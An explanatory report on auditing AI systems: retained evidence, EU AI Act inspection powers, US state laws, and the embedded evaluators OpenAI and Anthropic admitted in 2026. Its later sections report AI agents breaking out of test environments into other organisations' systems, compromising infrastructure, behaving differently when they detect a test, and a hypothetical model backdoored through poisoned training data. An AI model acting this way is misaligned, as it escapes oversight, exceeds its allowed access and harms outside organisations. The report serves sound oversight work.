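Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to draft police reports from the audio, but not the video, of officers' body cameras. An officer fills in some bracketed gaps, edits the draft and exports the result.

EFF, a US digital rights group, concluded in July 2025 that there is "no meaningful way to audit Draft One usage", Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, even for a police chief. According to beSpacific's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the product does not save drafts or record which parts of a report the AI wrote. Axon promotes an audit log as its main transparency measure, but EFF obtained examples and could learn little from them about how officers used the product. EFF campaigns against this use of AI, so its wording deserves some caution, but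 the absence of saved drafts is a fact about the product's design.

The missing draft can matter in court. Suppose a driver says on the recording, "I had two beers on Sunday," and the report of a Tuesday stop reads, "The driver admitted to drinking." The recording shows that the sentence is misleading, but not how it got there. The AI may have written it and the officer missed it, or the AI may have quoted the driver correctly and the officer changed the words. An AI error suggests a fault that could affect thousands of reports, while a change by the officer raises doubts about this officer's honesty. A defence lawyer with the first draft could quickly tell which had happened.

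Access to the model cannot replace the lost draft. Even an examiner with the full weights could only run the recording through the model again and get a new draft. That draft might differ from the original because language models usually choose their words partly at random, or because she is running a later version. She could measure how often the model makes this kind of mistake, but she could not prove that it made the mistake in this report.

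California responded with Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026. It requires police agencies to state on a report that AI helped write it and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The law makes agencies create the material in the first three rows of the table, but it doesn't give anyone access to the model.

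Comparing the first draft with the final report shows what changed, but not how carefully the officer read the parts that stayed the same. If the two are identical, the draft may have been excellent, or the officer may have approved it unread. A record of how long the document was open would help a little, but an officer could leave it open without reading it.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, took a simpler approach and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, according to EFF's review of 2025. This policy avoids having to work out which parts the officer wrote and which the AI wrote. But prosecutors can enforce it only if they know which reports involved AI, and if an officer hides her use of it, her report looks like any other.

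### Evidence with a short life

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence that an AI system leaves behind by how quickly it disappears. The values in the computer's working memory may vanish before the next request arrives. The full text given to the model, including any documents the system looked up, usually disappears with the request unless someone has arranged to save it. Logs last longer, if they exist. Collections of reference documents survive, but their contents change. The model's weights and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer.

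As a result, the people who first notice harm often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an invented example in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has logs, instructions and reference documents, and can show that a corrupted document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. The model's developer can trace the behaviour to examples planted in the training data. A regulator has only the assistant's outputs, and the developer has updated the model by the time the regulator starts to test it.

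Without a verifiable, dated record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and documents behind it, a regulator can't be sure that it is examining the model that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call such a record *model version attestation*. A version name in a log is weaker evidence, because a company can change a model without changing its name.

Kroll and colleagues' commitments could supply part of this. A developer could publish a commitment to each version of its model, and the vendor could save the matching string with each of Dana's marks. An examiner could later check that the file she received from the developer was the one it had committed to. Proving that the developer had run that file on Dana's answers would also require a zero-knowledge proof or trustworthy hardware that reports what it is running.

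Audit findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. If an auditor approved the screening product in March and the vendor switched to a new language model in April, the approval would lapse until someone had checked the new version. This works only if the vendor records the change and tells the auditor.

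### Secrets, security, privacy and cost

Companies worry that examiners will reveal trade secrets. Other industries deal with this through contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers. For the most sensitive AI material, they suggest that a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, and directors and sometimes regulators would get the full findings. The agreement has to let examiners report faults, or the company could use it to hide them.

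An examiner who works for several AI companies might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Casper and colleagues reply that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, which may be a greater risk. The comparison is fair, but examiners would add to that risk, so the rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest still matter.

Security is a stronger reason to restrict white-box access, because a thief who copied a model's weights could use the model without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box access*, in which the examiner runs her analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. She could do nearly everything that full white-box access allows, but she could not copy the model. In one variant, she writes her tests on a mock model to which she has complete access, then submits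 them to be run on the real one.

Keeping the weights on the developer's computers isn't always enough to protect a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and structure, and Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal values might let someone reconstruct the weights. But handing over a small part of the weights is unlikely to do much harm. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to object to particular requests, and somebody to settle the dispute. That person would need to be independent, or a developer could block every test it disliked on security grounds.

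If an interface is too limited, the examiner can work in a protected room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access only to the files an examiner needs, and a log of everything she does.

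Privacy creates a harder conflict, because the records that would help Dana contain her answers and work history. Rotterdam's data covered far more intimate matters, such as mental health and relationships. A protected computing environment can let an examiner analyse such records and take away only totals. Kroll and colleagues' proofs could let an oversight body confirm that an agency had followed its rule without seeing anyone's tax return or health record. But neither method would be enough if Dana wanted a person to reconsider her answers, because that person would have to read them.

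Deleting records early also protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence before anyone knows to ask for it. If the hospital group deleted its logs after 30 days and applicants had three months to complain, most complaints could arrive after the logs were gone. California's rule avoids this by requiring the draft to be kept as long as the report. The hospital group could keep its hiring logs until the complaint period ended and then delete them.

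Storing records costs little. If each of the 400 applications produced 10 kilobytes of text records, they would take up 4 megabytes, about as much as one photograph. Staff time costs more. Charnock and colleagues expect some AI companies to lack people who know how to set up secure access, and they suggest standard terms and a single member of staff to deal with the examiners. Proofs for large models are more expensive still. The hospital group could prove Dana's weighted sum with little computation, but proving how a model with billions of weights arrived at her 60 marks would take a vast amount.

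Some of these methods have been tried much more than others. Confidentiality agreements and on-site inspection are routine in other industries, but AI companies have mostly negotiated access case by case, on terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI has let customers retrain GPT-3.5 through an interface without receiving its weights, which shows that one white-box technique can work remotely. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that building a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface was still an open research problem. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that protected computing environments and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale. One such environment required all parties to be online at the same time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their procedure on a set of real investigations.

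Logs, version records and retained drafts need no such research. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the harder problem is making them cheap and switching them on by default, so that organisations use them. A vendor has little reason to do this if its customers never ask. When the hospital group buys the product, it could require the vendor by contract to log every mark, keep old versions available for testing and cooperate with an outside examiner.

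## Legal powers to demand records and inspect systems, 2024 to 2028

A hospital group can require logs and cooperation from its vendor by contract, but an outside authority needs a law to demand them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives national authorities powers over high-risk systems, which would include the product that screens Dana's application if she applied for a job in the EU. The Act also gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, separate powers over general-purpose models. US states have written narrower laws, mostly for companies that develop the most capable models.

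### When the EU's powers begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its high-risk rules. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
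| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row matters because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market. If Dana's vendor first sells its product in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the vendor later changes the design significantly. Selling a single unit before the deadline extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A private hospital group could therefore buy the unchanged product in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties. The vendor and a regulator might well disagree about whether a new language model inside the product counts as a significant change.

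### What the EU database will show

Under Article 71 of the Act, the Commission also runs an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, a page of its online guide to the Act, before selling a high-risk system, its developer must register both itself and the system. A public authority that uses the system must also register that use.

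Private deployers have no such duty, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database confirms. If Dana's hospital group were private, she could learn that the screening product existed but not that the group used it. She could find the group's name linked to the product only if the group were a public body.

Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These shortened entries give the system's name and purpose but leave out the description of its data and logic and the deployer's summary of its effects on fundamental rights. An official could see that a border agency used a particular risk-scoring tool, but would have to ask the agency what data went into it. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national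 registers instead.

The amendment also changed what some developers must register. A developer can decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have let these developers skip registration. The final text still requires them to register, but they no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons or the list of EU countries where the system is available.

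After the first deletion, a reader will still see which legal exemption the developer claims but not why the developer thinks it applies, so doubtful exemptions will be harder to spot. The developer must still write the full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. The second deletion affects the search for deployments more directly, because an inspector in Portugal can no longer tell from the entry whether the system is on sale there. Article 49, as shown on the Commission's page, still requires police and migration entries to include the deleted list of countries, so the drafters seem to have missed a cross-reference.

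The start date of the registration duty is also unclear. *Article 49*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it as 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not the fifth, which contains the registration duty. However, the duty, like the right to an explanation under Article 86, depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so a developer that hasn't registered could reasonably argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to register.

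### Logs that a deployer must keep

The amendment did not change the Act's logging rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Developers must give access to these logs to an authority that makes a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with authorities.

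These rules would stop a vendor from selling a high-risk product that kept no logs, the way Axon's report-writing tool keeps no drafts. But they don't require a hiring log to contain each mark, the model version or a record of which applications the recruiter opened. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as police face recognition. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. If hiring logs had to meet a similar list, they would have contained the answers to most of Dana's four questions.

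Six months may also be too short. If Dana complained seven months after her rejection, the hospital group might already have deleted the log, which would be lawful if six months suited the system's purpose.

### What inspectors can demand

The main inspection powers differ in who holds them and how far they reach.

| Provision | Who may ask | For what | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74(12) | National market surveillance authorities | Documents and the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system | Relevant to the authority's task and limited to what it needs |
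| Article 74(13) | The same authorities | Source code of a high-risk system | Needed to check compliance, after other tests and documents have run out or proved insufficient |
| Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and other information about a general-purpose model | Needed to assess the developer's compliance |
| Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | Access to the general-purpose model itself | Article 91 information is insufficient, or the office is investigating systemic risk |

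*Market surveillance authorities* check whether products on sale follow EU law. The European Commission's *Article 74* extends their ordinary powers to AI systems and to everyone the Act regulates, including deployers. Those powers come from a 2019 product safety law, which lets an authority inspect premises unannounced and ask a company about its distribution network. An inspector could therefore ask Dana's vendor which hospitals had bought the product, then ask each hospital for its logs. This could partly make up for the private deployers missing from the database, but only after someone had decided to investigate the vendor.

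Under the source code conditions, an inspector must show that documents and tests were not enough before she can request the code. This suits most disputes about deployment, because she does not need the vendor's code to find out, for example, that a recruiter stopped reading after 40 applications. The conditions would be a greater obstacle if she suspected a hidden fault.

She might also need information about the language model, which belongs to another company. The Act, as reproduced by Springlex, an online collection of EU laws, lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help when it can't finish an investigation without that information. If the model's developer had also built the screening product, the AI Office would supervise the product directly, but the hospital group would still answer to the national authority.

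For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, which would help preserve evidence that the company would otherwise delete. A company that refuses faces penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also get material under the Act. Under the amendment, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the developer or deployer if necessary. They keep any power they already had to ask a company directly.

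### Inspecting a general-purpose model

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission start with an informal dialogue and then request documents (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request. If the information it receives is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives (European Commission, *Article 92*).

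Article 92 mentions interfaces and source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, fills this gap. Access may include:

- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- tools to inspect and change the system's state during use;
- every level of access that the developer's own staff have.

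This would allow what Casper and colleagues call white-box access. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer being evaluated can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the examiners' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This helps keep the test questions secret, but it also removes a record that could show whether someone had copied the weights, so the Commission would need to keep its own secure log.

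Even a full evaluation of the model would not show the Commission which employers use it to mark applicants.

### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them, sending requests for information to AI developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported this in late August 2026, citing the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date looks more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Virkkunen publicised the requests that weekend.

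The Commission sent two sets of questions. According to Mondaq, one was for developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives more than 30 companies as the total for both sets. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't resolve this discrepancy or tell whether a particular developer got a request.

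The requests were probably binding, though their title suggests otherwise. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and it obliges the developer to supply what the Commission asks for.

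*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A month later the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026), which notes that a request doesn't establish that a company broke the law. The answers to the questions about monitoring could reveal something about how people use the models, but the public will see only what the Commission or the companies release.

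### Researchers with their own questions

The AI Act's inspection powers belong to authorities and the experts they appoint. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 also gives independent researchers access to data, but only from online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher applies to a national regulator called the digital services coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. Her project has to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to fundamental rights, or what platforms do about them. If the coordinator approves her as a *vetted researcher*, it requires the platform to give her the data. The platform has 15 days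 to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and must propose another way to meet the request.

Vetted researchers have to publish their results free of charge, whereas experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential. A researcher could use Article 40 to study whether LinkedIn, a designated platform, shows clerks' jobs to men more often than to women, but not to study the hospital group's own screening, because the hospital group isn't a platform.

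Detailed rules for vetted access took effect in October 2025. The early enforcement cases concern a simpler duty in the same article, to let researchers use platforms' public data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found Meta and TikTok in breach of this duty. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing this kind of research. If platforms resist sharing even public data, disputes over internal data will probably be harder.

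### US state laws on frontier developers

Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but it is voluntary, so new disclosure duties in the United States have come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its more extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

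Those large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new model, a developer also publishes a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers may black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they must give the reason and keep the full version for five years.

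New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers. They must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. This addresses a weakness in the other two laws, under which the public relies largely on the developer's own description of its conduct. How much an audit adds will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish.

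Two California bills from 2025 concern the people and organisations that check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and it offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Rules for auditors could improve audits of both developers and deployers, such as the hospital group, but AB 1405 did not require the hospital group to commission an audit.

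None of these measures would tell Dana much. SB 53 could lead a developer to state that its model is intended for analysing documents, but the developer need not name the vendor or the hospital group. The vendor probably trains no frontier model and so has no duties under SB 53. This limit is sensible for a law about catastrophic risk, but it means that finding ordinary deployments depends on laws on hiring, policing and other specific uses.

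### Whether to compel disclosure

Companies object to compulsory inspection mainly on grounds of secrecy, cost and the effect on innovation. The secrecy argument is strongest for model weights, but even there it is a better reason to control how examiners work than to refuse all inspection. It is weaker when the examiner wants only a hospital's log, which can show that a tool was in use without revealing how it works.

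The EU accepted part of the argument about cost, acknowledging in the amendment's preamble that late standards and unfinished national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a fair reason to postpone technical requirements, since a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. It is a less convincing reason to postpone simple duties, such as keeping existing logs for six months, which the EU also did. Removing the summary of reasons from the database form can't save much, because the developer still has to write the full assessment.

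Compliance work that takes the same time regardless of a company's size can also discourage new companies. If it takes 500 hours, a vendor with 1,000 customers spends half an hour per customer, while a new vendor with ten spends 50 hours per customer. The EU responded with simpler documentation for smaller firms, and California with its revenue threshold. The EU's approach is better for finding where AI is used, because a small vendor's product can still reject thousands of applicants.

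The best argument for giving regulators legal powers is that companies otherwise choose what to volunteer and to whom. In May 2026, before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Voluntary access can be extensive, but the company decides who gets it, and Anthropic had security reasons to keep the number small. Under Article 92, the Commission no longer has to wait for a company to offer access.

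However, legally requiring an answer does not guarantee a true one. A law required California's first inventory of high-risk systems, but the inventory listed none while the corrections department was using COMPAS. An authority also has to check the answers, which takes staff and technical skill. The EU's amendment calls for the AI Office to have adequate resources, including enough permanent experts, but leaves the amount to the budget.

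## Internal use at AI companies and the outside evaluators of 2026

An authority can demand records only about models it knows exist, and AI companies often use new models themselves long before announcing them. Use of a model inside the company that built it is called *internal deployment*. Because the developer is also the deployer, it can find out where the model runs and what tasks staff give it, but outsiders have no customer, public register or notice to learn this from.

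The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One finished training in July 2026, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. The oldest had finished training at least three months before the public read about it on 5 November. Employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence about productivity, but it suggests that staff had given the model a lot of work.

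### Why a test before release comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. The developer gave them a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved at some stage of training, and they looked for dangerous abilities or behaviour. OpenAI says it has used such tests since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including deception and offensive cybersecurity.

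Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the final checkpoint are not enough. Apollo studies whether models work covertly against their developers.

- A model might do serious damage during internal deployment, for instance by tampering with its successor.
- Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
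- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

The first reason is timing, since even a perfect test on release day can't undo what the model did in the months before. The second would still apply if the evaluators tested the model earlier, because the same model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's setup.

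Suppose, for illustration, that the agents did this in 1 percent of runs with the internal setup. The rate with the public setup would then be below 0.01 percent. An examiner who ran the public version 1,000 times would have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it even once, by the same calculation as for the rare fault in Dana's screening product. Her runs would give her some evidence about ChatGPT but almost none about the agents inside the company.

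Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives some data on the third reason, from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how well six models respected warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of attempts in the test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models behave better when they notice a test.

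What the models took the test to be about seems to have mattered most. When they guessed correctly that it concerned warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they thought it concerned resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8 percent of the time. As a rough illustration, if four fifths of the attempts involved the right guess and the rest the wrong one, the overall score would be

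0.8 × 61.3 + 0.2 × 22.8 = 53.6 percent.

With the proportions reversed, it would be 30.5 percent for the same models. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, a test score can apparently be too low as well as too high. To find out which, an examiner needs records of actual use, which are held inside the company.

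### The incidents of summer 2026

Internal deployment became a public issue when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had left test environments that should have been sealed and had entered other organisations' systems. The agent in the Medicare case was also internal. These incidents all happened in the companies' own tests and research, so nobody could have found them by examining the products they sold.

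METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to Tom's Guide, METR then began investigating Anthropic's incidents too. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

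TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe outside observers working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. I would say only that they might have. OpenAI's own staff took weeks to find the Medicare incident, even with more access than any outsider is likely to get. Outsiders would probably be more useful before an incident, by asking which systems the company's monitoring did not cover.

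### From pledges to agreements

Earlier in the year, METR had examined internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were about to release anything. But METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

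On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners who work within an AI company with some of the access its staff have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

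Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, unlike the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

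The accord and Altman's pledge set different standards. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro). A company could arrange such assessments without giving anyone the access of an employee. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited the accord but not the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reads this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the weaker commitment.

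Reuters reported in mid-October that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. The company was also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

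OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring.
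- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

### What the agreements allow

The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms are METR's at Anthropic, and Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI. Reuters reports METR's terms, drawing on Anthropic's announcement. Transluce sets out its terms in full in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements that Mowshowitz quotes, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

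| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Not stated |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems and records open | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, data and training records; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning text; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
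| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything beyond the agreed claims, models and periods; material withheld for technical, security or trade-secret reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Staff interviews | Part of Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Not mentioned |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can question it publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Trade secrets and other non-public information; Transluce can state whether this affected its conclusions |
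| Right to publish | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with a special rule for what staff say | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |

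The agreements differ most in the access they give by default. METR's agreement with Anthropic starts with the access an internal team has and lists exceptions. OpenAI's agreements list what evaluators may see and leave them to ask for the rest, but evaluators can't ask for a dataset they have never heard of. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will learn about some of the gaps.

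Transluce's terms allow its staff to study a model that only OpenAI uses, but the public will get results only on released models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears complaints about access and redactions that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's managers.

Keeping customer data off limits is easy to defend, since the data could include Dana's answers to the hospital group's questions. But it may also keep METR from learning which customers use Claude to mark applications.

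Anthropic plans three tiers of access for its evaluators, according to Reuters:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions.
3. Those in the third have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

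METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe how deeply an examiner can look into a model and how much she is told about it. Anthropic's tiers also determine whether she can publish without permission, which may matter more to the public.

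### What staff tell the evaluators

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI attested to it or if Apollo found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise, Apollo could only report that OpenAI declined to attest to it and explain how this limits its conclusions.

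The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong or speak loosely about a system they don't work on, and a company may fairly object to a casual remark appearing as a finding. But the rule is least useful where written evidence is missing. If nobody logged the monitoring system's status, the engineer's memory may be the only evidence of the gap, and the company whose conduct is in question decides whether to confirm it.

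The restrictions also affect whom evaluators can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would probably hesitate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to speak to employees.

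OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and can request statements from the company about things they learned informally.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to admit such credible evaluators, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. The terms support both criticisms, since an employee working on model safety would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

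Apollo had called its pilot an ambitious first step in November, but the disagreement grew in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق للباحثين؟* (2026) reported that a member of OpenAI's technical staff answered that this part was the whole training run of a frontier model, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reaffirmed the company's commitment to safety.

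Both descriptions could be accurate. A complete training run produces an enormous amount of evidence, and six people could spend months studying it. But Apollo's pilot was supposed to examine four claims in two stages, and one of those claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A training run can't settle that claim, because Apollo would need records of what the models did after OpenAI's staff began working with them, which it plans to cover in the second of its two reports.

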